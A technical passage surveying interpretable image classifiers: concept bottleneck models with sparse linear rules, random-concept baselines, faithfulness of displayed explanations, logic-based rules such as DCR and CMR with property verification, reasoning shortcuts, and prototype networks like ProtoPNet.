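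Each share also splits into the concept's effect on the target logit and its effect on the foil logit. In the toy example, wheels contribute 3.6 to the margin, half by raising the truck logit and half by lowering the cat logit. When Visser and colleagues studied how a ResNet50 distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds, which it often confuses, they found that several concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled. One of the ten beagle concepts favoured the foxhound, which a ranking of concepts by their importance for "beagle" would not reveal. The network confuses beagles less often with Rhodesian ridgebacks, and for that pair more of the concepts raised the beagle logit while barely affecting the ridgeback logit.

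To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts from the embeddings and measured the margin again. Across 202 pairs of classes, the margin moved in the predicted direction more than when they removed random concepts. The advantage over a ranking for a single class was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. Because ten concepts only approximate an embedding, Visser and colleagues trust the order and sign of the scores more than their exact size.

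### Sparse rules

A list of contributions is useful only if it is short enough to read. The label-free model for ImageNet has about 4.5 million weights. To set most of them to zero, Oikarinen and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

class loss + λ [(1 − α) ½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁]

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.99, almost all of the penalty comes from the absolute values. This part grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the class loss by more than it increases the penalty. A squared penalty almost vanishes near zero and would leave many small weights in place. In the ImageNet model, 34,550 weights remained nonzero.

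Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, provided the algorithm that makes it practical to train sparse rules at this scale. It alternates between reducing the class loss on a batch of images and shrinking the weights, setting the smallest to zero. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, still use it to train one sparse rule for broad categories such as "dog" and another for the breeds. They then train the two rules together, keeping the zero weights at zero so that the discarded concepts do not return.

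People can read the remaining weights as a description of a class. In the label-free ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both orange and lemon. This concept separates the two from other classes but does little to separate them from each other. Orange colours support orange, while yellow colours and limes support lemon.

A person can also edit the weights. When the model mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "a green color" for grasshopper and lowered it by the same amount for cricket. They made five such edits, changing ten weights. On the validation images, 38 wrong predictions became correct and 17 correct ones became wrong, so accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%.

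Some 30 weights per class are still a lot to read. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) propose a standard measure called the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. The toy classifier has an NEC of 3. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to inspect easily. To reach the target, they start with a penalty so strong that almost all weights are zero, relax it step by step, and finally remove the smallest weights.

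*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure limits the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. But a single class may need many concepts if its images vary, as with pineapples, which look different in a field and on a plate. The paper instead proposes the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the number of concepts needed to cover a fixed share of the contributions, usually 95%, averaged over images and classes. In the toy example, the contributions to truck have absolute values of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The two largest, wheels and metallic, cover 86% of the total, so it takes two concepts to reach 80% and all three to reach 95%.

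De Santis and colleagues also changed the source of the concepts, extracting them from the network's own embeddings with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-4.1 names the concepts and labels about 1,000 images for each, and a new concept layer is trained on these labels. Even with rules limited to an NCC of 5, the resulting model reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB and 72.2% on ImageNet, within four percentage points of the original networks. The label-free model reached 58.1% and 62.2% at the same limit. *AnyBottle* (2026) also starts from a dictionary of learned concepts, and on five of six datasets it needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than an ordinary linear classifier on the same dictionary.

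### What random concepts achieve

A rule can be accurate without relying on the meaning of its concepts. Srivastava and colleagues showed this by replacing the concept layer's weights with random numbers, so that each "concept" was an arbitrary weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and training only the final rule.

A small case shows why this can work. Suppose that an embedding has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and that the best classifier uses the logit 3z₁ + z₂. Two meaningless concepts have the scores c₁ = z₁ + z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. The rule 2c₁ + c₂ then equals

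2(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂

and recovers the best classifier exactly. We could call the two concepts "wheels" and "ears" without changing a single prediction.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let the embedding have d entries, let k be the number of random concepts, and let w be the weights of any linear classifier on the embedding. The average squared error of the best linear rule on the random concepts is at most

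λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as entries in the embedding. The proof assumes a dense rule, which can use every concept for every class.

They then measured accuracy under a limit on the number of concepts. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5, followed by the average over six limits from 5 to 30. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

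| Dataset and encoder | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 / 39.6 | 52.9 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 62.7 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| CUB, ResNet18 trained on birds | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |

With CLIP as the encoder, a limit of five concepts separates real concepts from random ones fairly well. In the last row, however, random concepts beat the label-free model, probably because the encoder had already learned to distinguish the 200 species, so a few arbitrary measurements of its embeddings are enough to classify most images. A low NEC therefore does not guarantee that the concept names matter, and a model's accuracy should be compared with that of random concepts on the same encoder under the same limit.

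VLG-CBM itself failed a test of this kind. It uses an object detector to label the training images, but it looks for each concept only in images of the classes a language model has assigned it to. De Santis and colleagues replaced its concepts on CUB with random words, and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. A word that counts as present only in images of one species is almost a label for that species. When they labelled every concept across all images, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did slightly better than random words when each prediction could use only a few concepts.

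Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to models in which the concept layer is linear too. If the scores are c = Vz for a matrix V, and the logits are Wc, then

W(Vz) = (WV)z

and the two layers amount to a single linear classifier on the embedding. Such models reached over 85% on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. A tight limit on the weights, or a list with fewer concepts than the embedding has entries, restricts which classifiers the product WV can represent, so the names are not irrelevant in every linear model. Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step into the concept layer, which stops the two matrices from merging and makes accuracy depend more on the choice of concepts. It does not ensure that each score measures what its name says.

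*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that concept layers added to trained networks were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, and random concepts helped less there than in a single flat rule. For dense rules with many concepts, accuracy is thus almost no evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Nor is the fact that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, since this also holds for a model with random concepts.

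### What a displayed explanation leaves out

Many models have too many concepts to display, so papers usually show the five with the largest contributions. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such a selection accounts for the prediction by keeping only the five largest weights for each class on CUB. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions, and 81% and 98% for LaBo and LM4CV, two other models built with language models. It changed 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which is unsurprising because its rule already averaged five weights per class.

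*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) examines one prediction by a model that recognizes activities in photographs. The model correctly labelled a picture "frying", and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and when Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the model predicted "cooking". The other 307 contributions were small and hard to interpret, yet together they were about as large as the top eight.

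An explanation like "stove, kitchen, oven" is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it leaves out part of what determined the prediction. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) measures how convincing explanations are. Annotators saw a photograph, its correct class, and two models' predictions, each with up to five top concepts. They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons among the label-free model, VLG-CBM, and Tapli and colleagues' CBM-Suite, and all three agreed in only 31% of cases.

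Karadag and colleagues use five vision-language models as judges to rate further models without new annotators. Each judge scores explanations from 1 to 9, and an explanation's rating is the sum of its five scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judges see one explanation at a time because, when they were shown two together, swapping the order changed their choice in 17% to 33% of cases. When people preferred one of two explanations, the summed scores favored the same one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 83% of the time when the annotators were unanimous.

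The ratings rank the models differently than accuracy does. On CUB, CaBM, which classifies images from written captions, had the highest rating at 0.71 and an accuracy of 77%. CBM-Suite was the most accurate at 87% but was rated 0.49. V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes and the lowest rating. On photographs of scenes, the three rated models were rated between 0.58 and 0.60, too close to rank them with any confidence.

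A high rating is no evidence of faithfulness, because neither the annotators nor the judges see the rest of the computation. The display also rescales the top contributions to add up to 1, so five concepts that account for a tenth of the total look the same as five that account for all of it. The judges' instructions mention faithfulness, but the judges' task is to assess whether the weights are plausible. Karadag and colleagues say that the rankings are "not proof that the top-ranked explanation is fully faithful". The pruning test of Srivastava and colleagues addresses faithfulness directly by rerunning the model without the concepts that the display leaves out.

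### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a linear rule, a concept has the same effect whatever the other scores are. In the toy example, raising the ears score by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.5 whether or not the picture contains wheels. Some classes depend on combinations of concepts, and a linear rule cannot represent all such combinations.

The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Imagine a classifier that checks photographs of shoeboxes, with the concepts "left shoe" (p) and "right shoe" (q), each scored 0 or 1. A box belongs to the class "incomplete pair" if it contains exactly one shoe, and otherwise to the class "other". A linear rule has the margin

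m(p, q) = β + sp + tq

which must be positive for incomplete pairs and negative for the rest. Adding up the margins of the two incomplete boxes gives

m(1, 0) + m(0, 1) = 2β + s + t

and adding up those of the empty and the full box gives

m(0, 0) + m(1, 1) = 2β + s + t

The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, but they are equal, so no choice of weights works, however much training data there is.

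A third concept, "both shoes", solves the problem. If its score r is 1 only for a full box, the margin −0.5 + p + q − 2r is 0.5 for each incomplete pair and −0.5 for the other two boxes. Whether a linear rule is enough therefore depends on the list of concepts. A non-linear rule could work without the extra concept, but it would be harder to read.

If the scores can take values between 0 and 1, training can also get around the limit by distorting them. Suppose the concept layer gives each shoe a score of 1 when it is alone and 0.4 when both are present. The margin p + q − 0.9 is then 0.1 for an incomplete pair, −0.1 for a full box and −0.9 for an empty one. The linear rule classifies every box correctly, but only because the score for "left shoe" also depends on whether the right shoe is present, which is a form of leakage.

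## Logical rules and decision trees over concepts

A logical rule can describe the shoebox example that the weighted sum could not classify. If p means "the box holds a left shoe" and q means "the box holds a right shoe", the box holds an incomplete pair when (p and not q) or (q and not p). The rule needs no extra concept or weights, and anyone can test it on the four possible boxes. However, it requires p and q to be true or false, whereas a network computes scores.

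A threshold of 0.5 usually converts concept scores to true or false. In the toy example, the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) make wheels and metallic true and ears false. The rule "truck if wheels and not ears" therefore holds, and the prediction is truck. Changes that leave every score on the same side of 0.5, such as a change from 0.60 to 0.61, do not affect the prediction. However, a network can still leak information through which concepts it pushes above 0.5.

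### Soft logic

A threshold provides no useful gradient for training, because a small change in a score almost never changes the class. Soft logic, also called fuzzy logic, extends "and", "or" and "not" to scores between 0 and 1, so that a small change in a score can change the rule's output. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) describe two versions in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*.

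| Operation | Product logic | Min-max (Gödel) logic |
|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | a × b | min(a, b) |
| a or b | a + b − ab | max(a, b) |

Product logic and min-max logic both agree with ordinary logic when every score is 0 or 1. For "wheels and not ears", the photograph scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in product logic and min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 in min-max logic.

Product logic treats the scores like probabilities of independent events, so a long rule gets a low value even if each condition is probably true. Twenty conditions at 0.9 each give 0.12. The product can also disagree with the thresholded rule, since two conditions at 0.7 both count as true but their product is 0.49. In min-max logic, a rule built from "and", "or" and "not" exceeds 0.5 exactly when the thresholded rule is true, provided that no score is exactly 0.5. The drawback is that only the lowest score in an "and"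 affects the result, so training adjusts one concept at a time.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one concept at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a class. A tree for the toy example could test for wheels first and predict cat if there are none. If there are wheels, it tests for ears and predicts cat if there are ears and truck if there are none. The conditions along each path are joined by "and", and paths that lead to the same class are joined by "or". Training determines which concept is tested at each step. The user sees the whole tree and the path that a photograph took through it, and this path is the actual computation from scores to class.

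A decision tree has no gradient, so the concept predictor cannot be trained jointly with it. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a bottleneck model with a small neural network as its rule, then thresholded the predicted concept scores at 0.5 and fitted a tree to the results. Without the threshold, the tree could split on whether the score for "metallic" exceeds 0.605, and so use differences between scores that the threshold removes.

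### Formulas extracted from a network

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, let a small neural network decide the class and derive a formula from it afterwards. The network takes concept scores as input, and penalties and pruning limit how many of them it uses. The formula comes from a truth table:

1. Run the trained network on the data, and threshold both the concept scores and the class output at 0.5.
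2. Write down each combination of concepts for which the network predicted the class, such as "wheels and metallic and not ears".
3. Join the combinations with "or", dropping rare ones if necessary, and simplify the result.

If the network also predicted truck for "wheels and not metallic and not ears", the two combinations simplify to "wheels and not ears".

The user sees this formula, but the network makes the prediction, which can differ from the formula's. Photographs with scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.6, 0.45) fall into the same row of the truth table, but the network may assign them to different classes. Ciravegna and colleagues define fidelity as the share of predictions on which the network and the formula agree. Fidelity was 95% on CUB and 88% on records of intensive-care patients when they pruned the network's inputs once for all examples, and 89% and 76% when they pruned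 separately for each example. A decision tree's fidelity is always 100% because the tree predicts by applying its rule.

Trees did worse in other respects. On CUB, a tree with up to five levels of questions classified 81.6% of images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the network with pruned inputs. The tree's rules averaged 46 terms when written out as formulas, compared with 15 for the network's.

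An extracted formula also gives answers for combinations of concepts that the data never contained. One network that learned to recognize even digits had the formula "not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine". The formula is correct for any image in which the concept predictor recognizes the digit, but it also gives "even" for a smudge with no digit score above 0.5.

### A new rule for each input

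The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) of Barbiero and colleagues computes the class from the rule itself, but it generates a new rule for every input. It represents each concept both by a score and by an embedding of its own, a longer vector that can hold more information. For each class, two small networks read these embeddings. One assigns the concept a role, which is 1 if the rule needs the concept to be present and 0 if it needs it to be absent. The other assigns a relevance rᵢ, which is 0 if the rule ignores the concept. Let ℓᵢ be the concept's score if the role is 1, and one minus the score if the role is 0. The class then has the value

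minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

A concept with relevance 0 contributes 1, so it does not affect the minimum. Suppose that for our photograph the networks give wheels role 1 and ears role 0, both with relevance 1, and give metallic relevance 0. The value for truck is then min(0.9, 1, 0.8) = 0.8, and the user sees the rule "truck if wheels and not ears".

On a task of adding two handwritten digits, DCR reached 97.4% accuracy without labels for the digits. Systems given the rules of addition in advance reached between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR also generated sensible rules, such as one that gives a sum of 17 for a 9 followed by an 8.

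However, the rule depends on the embeddings as well as the scores. For the same scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), the networks could generate "truck if ears", which has the value 0.2. Two photographs with identical scores can therefore get different classes, so DCR is not a bottleneck model in the strict sense. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained models on one set of face attributes and tested them on a partly different set. Interpretable rules that used only the scores did little better than guessing, while DCR still worked, which they attribute to the extra information in the embeddings.

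Joining the rules for all training images with "or" gives an overview of a class. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this summary may not match the model's exact reasoning. A new photograph can also produce a rule nobody has seen before, so there is no complete list of rules to check.

In some systems the displayed rule is only part of the decision. In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules and a vision-language model scores their conditions. A rule's score is the minimum over its conditions, and a class's score is the maximum over its rules. The final score is a weighted average of the class's score and an ordinary vision-language model's prediction. In the paper's example, the ordinary model gives a blood cell a probability of 0.48 of being a basophil, and the best rule gives 0.95. The rule changes the outcome there, but might not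 have with a smaller weight. *CLMN* (2025) describes a text classifier with role and relevance networks like those of DCR, and acknowledges that its rules would classify badly without the underlying feature vectors.

### Logic gates inside a weighted sum

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, keep the linear rule but apply it to the outputs of logic gates. Each gate, such as "and", "implies" or exclusive-or, combines a pair of concepts. There are 16 possible gates for two true-or-false inputs. During training, the model computes a soft version of all 16 for every pair, learns a weight for each gate, and passes the largest weighted output to the linear rule, which produces the class logits. The pairs can be random, since learned pairs worked no better.

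The soft version of exclusive-or is a + b − 2ab, which becomes p + q − 2pq for the shoebox. The product pq is 1 only when the box is full, so the gate already includes the missing concept "both shoes".

On CUB, this model reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a bottleneck model with an ordinary linear rule and 72.6% for one with a small neural network. On a dataset covering more than 500 types of scene, it only matched the linear rule, at about 85%. Vemuri and colleagues also generated pictures of simple objects whose classes followed known formulas. Their model recovered the three formulas they report and made no errors, while DCR misclassified between 0.4% and 1.7% of the pictures.

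The user sees a weighted sum of short statements, which can be harder to interpret than they look. For example, one statement for the ringed kingfisher is that a spotted wing implies black upper parts. Every bird without a spotted wing satisfies this statement, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. The weights also have to be interpreted like those in any other linear rule, which includes comparing logits between classes.

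### A memory of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of Debot and colleagues has a fixed list of rules for each class, and a neural network chooses among them. Training learns the rules, but once it is over they no longer change. Each rule requires, forbids or ignores each concept. For truck, a memory of two rules could look like this:

| Rule | Wheels | Metallic | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|
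| A | required | ignored | forbidden |
| B | ignored | required | forbidden |

Rule A is "wheels and not ears". Rule B, "metallic and not ears", could help with photographs where something hides the wheels.

For each input, the selector network gives every rule a probability. The model evaluates each rule on the concept scores and averages the results, using these probabilities as weights:

P(truck | x) = Σⱼ P(rule j | x) × Πᵢ tⱼᵢ

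The factor tⱼᵢ is cᵢ if rule j requires concept i, 1 − cᵢ if it forbids the concept, and 1 if it ignores it. For our photograph, rule A has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and rule B has 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is

0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.66

and the model predicts truck. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues thresholded the scores first. Both rules are then true for this photograph, and the probability is 1 whatever the selector does.

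The concept predictor, the selector and the rules learn together from concept and class labels. During training, each rule has a probability for each of a concept's three roles, and afterwards the most likely role becomes final. Another term in the objective favours rules that resemble the images they apply to. For an image of the class, a role that agrees with the concept's label contributes a factor of 1, "ignored" contributes 0.5, and a role that contradicts the label contributes 0. If two metallic trucks share a rule, requiring "metallic" gives 1 × 1 = 1 and ignoring it gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only one of the trucks is metallic, requiring or forbidding the concept gives 0, so ignoring it is better.

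### Accuracy, recovered rules and edits

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with other rules on several tasks. In the table, "sums" means adding two handwritten digits, and "sums, gaps" is the same task without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. "Faces" means predicting three attributes of a celebrity photograph, with all three required to be right, and "reviews" means judging restaurant reviews. These four columns give accuracy in per cent. The column for ten bird species gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50.

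| Rule | Sums | Sums, gaps | Faces | Reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 49.6 | 83.2 | 51.8 |
| Small neural network | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 83.7 | 55.8 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 67.3 | 50.0 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 85.1 | 60.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 88.7 | 64.1 |

The linear rule fails on sums for the same reason it fails on exclusive-or. A sum of 1, for example, requires one digit to be 1 and the other to be 0. With the full set of concepts, a tree does about as well as CMR on sums. CMR outperforms the tree most where concepts are missing, by 17 points on sums and 14 on faces. It also leads by 8 points on birds, although Debot and colleagues consider the bird concepts complete.

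In all three runs on the full set of digit concepts, CMR found every correct rule, one for each pair of digits. On another task, classifying red or green digits as even or odd, it again found all the correct rules and learned to ignore the colour. When Debot and colleagues replaced the predicted digits with the true ones, CMR's accuracy on sums rose from 97.3% to 100%, and DCR's rose from 90.7% to 94.1%.

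People can also edit the rules. To test this, Debot and colleagues allowed only nine rules per sum, although ten pairs of digits add up to 9. CMR then learned some rules that covered several cases. One rule for a sum of 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0 by ignoring all four digit concepts involved. The researchers added all but one of the missing correct rules by hand and continued training. The selector started to use the new rule for 1 + 2, and the old rule came to cover only 3 + 0. In every run, the learned rules converged to the correct ones.

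A rule can also be edited to exclude a particular concept, which Debot and colleagues suggest as a way to remove bias. However, the selector could still respond to the same property in the image.

### Checking the memory before deployment

Since the rules are finite in number and explicit, one can test a property such as "never truck when ears are present" against all of them before using the model. Debot and colleagues do this by writing the classifier as a single logical formula. For the two-rule memory, it is

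truck ⇔ (A chosen and wheels and not ears) or (B chosen and metallic and not ears)

with the condition that the selector chooses exactly one of the two rules. Three concepts have eight combinations of true and false:

| Wheels | Metallic | Ears | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | false | false |
| no | yes | no | false | true |
| yes | no | no | true | false |
| yes | yes | no | true | true |
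| either | either | yes | false | false |

The last row stands for the four combinations with ears. Both rules are false in all of them, so the model cannot predict truck whichever rule the selector picks. This proves the property. Even without thresholding, the truck probability is at most 1 minus the ears score, because both rules contain the factor 1 − c_ears. An ears score above 0.5 therefore always gives a truck probability below 0.5.

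The property "always truck when there are wheels and no ears" fails because, for a wooden cart with wheels but no metal, rule A gives truck and rule B does not. The model may still not make this mistake, since the selector may never choose rule B for such pictures. Ruling out the mistake would require a proof about the selector network and its continuous inputs.

The number of combinations doubles with each concept, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Debot and colleagues point to standard verification tools for larger problems. But verifying a property of the form "never this class when this concept is present" only requires checking whether every rule in the list forbids the concept.

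They report checking that their model for faces never predicts wavy hair for a bald person, but they assume that the concept predictor never scores both "bald" and "blond hair" above 0.5. Two of the three rules for wavy hair forbid "bald". The third requires all twelve concepts, including "bald", "blond hair" and "brown hair", and they discount it because nobody is both bald and blond. But the architecture doesn't prevent the predictor from scoring all twelve above 0.5. If the predictor did so and the selector chose this rule, the model would predict wavy hair for somebody it had also classified as bald.

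### What the selector can decide by itself

The property check treats the selector as free to choose any rule, and the model gives no reason for the choice. This matters because the selector can sometimes determine the class alone. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can represent any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts are. The proof uses a memory with three rules:

- One rule ignores every concept, so it is always true.
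- One requires every concept, so it is false if any concept is absent.
- One forbids every concept, so it is false if any concept is present.

The selector predicts the class by choosing the rule that is always true and rejects it by choosing whichever other rule is false for the given scores. The concepts then have no influence on the answer.

Something close to this happened in the experiments. When the only concept for faces was "five o'clock shadow", CMR learned the same three rules for each of the three attributes: predict it always, predict it if there is a shadow, and predict it if there is no shadow. Its accuracy was still high, so the information must have come from the selector. For restaurant reviews, CMR learned an always-true rule for "positive" and another for "negative".

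The digit task with gaps shows the same effect more subtly. Without concepts for 0 and 1, the pairs 0 + 3 and 1 + 3 have identical concepts, a single 3. The memory contains the rule "one 3 and no other digit" both for a sum of 3 and for a sum of 4. The selector therefore has to distinguish 0 from 1 using the image, and some of the 94.7% accuracy on this task depends on that. On the full digit task, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept predictions, which made the model a true bottleneck.

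A user can notice an always-true rule by reading the memory. Such a rule also makes any check of the form "never this class when ..." fail. A property that passes the check holds whichever rule the selector picks. For example, if every rule for truck requires ears to be absent, the classifier cannot predict truck when the concept "ears" is present.

### Correct logic with the wrong concepts

The property check also assumes that the concept scores are right. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model applies correct logic to concepts that have acquired unintended meanings and still gets the training labels right. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights. A car has to stop for both, so the mistake does not show up when the only labels are "stop"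 and "go".

We can count how many such mistakes the labels allow. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". There are four possible situations: neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The model must classify "neither" correctly, or it would stop for no reason. It can classify each of the other three situations as any of the three and still stop. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning concepts, all of which predict stopping with perfect accuracy, but only one of which identifies the concepts correctly. The others can cause errors when the model must distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, for instance in an ambulance that may pass a red light but must stop for a pedestrian.

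If the model also learns the rule, the concepts and the rule can both be wrong and still fit the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a model has to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, but the training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and then subtract the second number from the first:

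| First digit | Second digit | Difference | Is the sum odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 − 0 = 0 | no |
| odd | odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | no |
| odd | even | 1 − 0 = 1 | yes |
| even | odd | 0 − 1 = −1 | yes |

The difference gives the correct label (0 for no, 1 for yes) in the first three rows. It fails only in the last row, which would be missing from a test set with the same gap.

Bortolotti and colleagues show that the number of shortcuts can grow exponentially and that fitting the labels generally does not rule them out. They derive conditions under which a model must learn the right concepts and the right rule, but find that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions in practice, even when combined with several remedies. Concept labels help, and all the CMR experiments used them. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), models with learned rules, including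 CMR, are prone to joint shortcuts without such labels.

Checking the rules cannot reveal a shortcut, because the check takes the concepts' truth values as given and does not use images. In the driving example, "always stop when there is a pedestrian" follows from the rule for all 27 assignments, including those in which the model classifies every pedestrian as a red light.

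## Rules based on similarity to prototypes, and how many similarities settle a prediction

A classifier can also store a description or an example of every class, compare the input with all of them, and predict the class that matches best. Such rules are easy to follow because people also justify how they identified a bird by saying that its head looks like that of a woodpecker they know. But the predicted class usually depends on many more comparisons than an explanation shows. For several of these models, one can calculate how many comparisons are enough to guarantee the class.

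### Matching concept scores to a description

The simplest description is a list of attributes. In the toy example, a truck has wheels, is metallic and has no ears, which gives the vector (1, 1, 0) over the three concepts. A cat has the vector (0, 0, 1). The photograph has the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), a vector of length 1.1, and its cosine similarities with the two descriptions are

truck: (0.9 + 0.6) / (1.1 × √2) = 0.96

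cat: 0.2 / 1.1 = 0.18

so the model predicts truck.

Dividing both values by 1.1 does not change which is larger, so this rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with the weights (0.71, 0.71, 0) for truck and (0, 0, 1) for cat. The weights come from the descriptions, not from training, so a developer can add a class without any photographs of it. A wooden cart needs only the description (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.82 with our photograph. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes attribute matching as the early form of zero-shot learning, the recognition of classes that had no training images.

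The choice of measure can change the prediction. For example, a faint photograph might have the scores (0.3, 0.3, 0.35). Its cosine is 0.77 with the truck description and 0.64 with the cat description, so the cosine rule predicts truck. But its squared distance is 1.10 from the truck description and 0.60 from the cat description, so a rule that picks the nearest description predicts cat. The distance from truck is larger because the photograph scores far below the truck description on two attributes.

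### Matching an image to a class name

CLIP classifies images in a similar way but without a list of attributes. It embeds the name of each candidate class as text and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This works for any class with a name, but it outputs only one number per class and no concepts.

Ozdemir and colleagues split this number into concept contributions. Let v be the image embedding and tₖ the text embedding of class k, both scaled to length 1, and let A be a matrix with one column per concept. Then vA lists the image's concept scores and tₖA lists the class's concept scores. The new score of class k is

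Σⱼ (vA)ⱼ (tₖA)ⱼ

and each term is the contribution of one concept. The columns of A start as CLIP's text embeddings of phrases such as "has feathers". Training then balances two aims, keeping the columns close to these embeddings and keeping the class probabilities close to CLIP's. A factor λ sets the weight of the second aim.

The contributions add up exactly to the new score, which only approximates CLIP's. To measure how much accuracy the approximation loses, Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested it with all classes as candidates. The harmonic mean of the accuracies on trained and withheld classes was 46.5% on CUB, compared with 47.4% for CLIP, and 48.1% on the full ImageNet, compared with 53.0%. Even where their accuracies are similar, the two classifiers may still disagree on individual images.

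A larger λ brings the accuracy closer to CLIP's but makes the columns match the named concepts less closely. On 100 ImageNet classes, the harmonic mean rose from 36% at λ = 0.01 to 68% at λ = 1, one point below CLIP. At λ = 100 it was about 69%, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top contributions.

Even at moderate settings, some top concepts were not visible in the image, such as "a hammock" for a picture of the sea. This can happen because each concept's contribution is its image score multiplied by its class score. An image score of 0.2 times a class score of 0.9 gives 0.18, the same as 0.6 times 0.3. A concept strongly associated with the class name can therefore rank high even if the image gives little evidence for it.

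### Comparing parts of an image with stored parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known prototype classifier, the prototypical part network or ProtoPNet. Its prototypes are embeddings of small parts of training images. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors is the embedding of one patch.
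2. The prototype layer computes the distance d between every patch embedding and every prototype. Chen and colleagues use ten prototypes per class, so a model for the 200 species in CUB has 2,000.
3. A formula converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches. This number is the prototype's activation.
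5. A linear rule computes the class logits from the activations.

The similarity rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a distance of 0.1 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. When Chen and colleagues classified a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head of that species, and its wing 4.4 to a stored wing.

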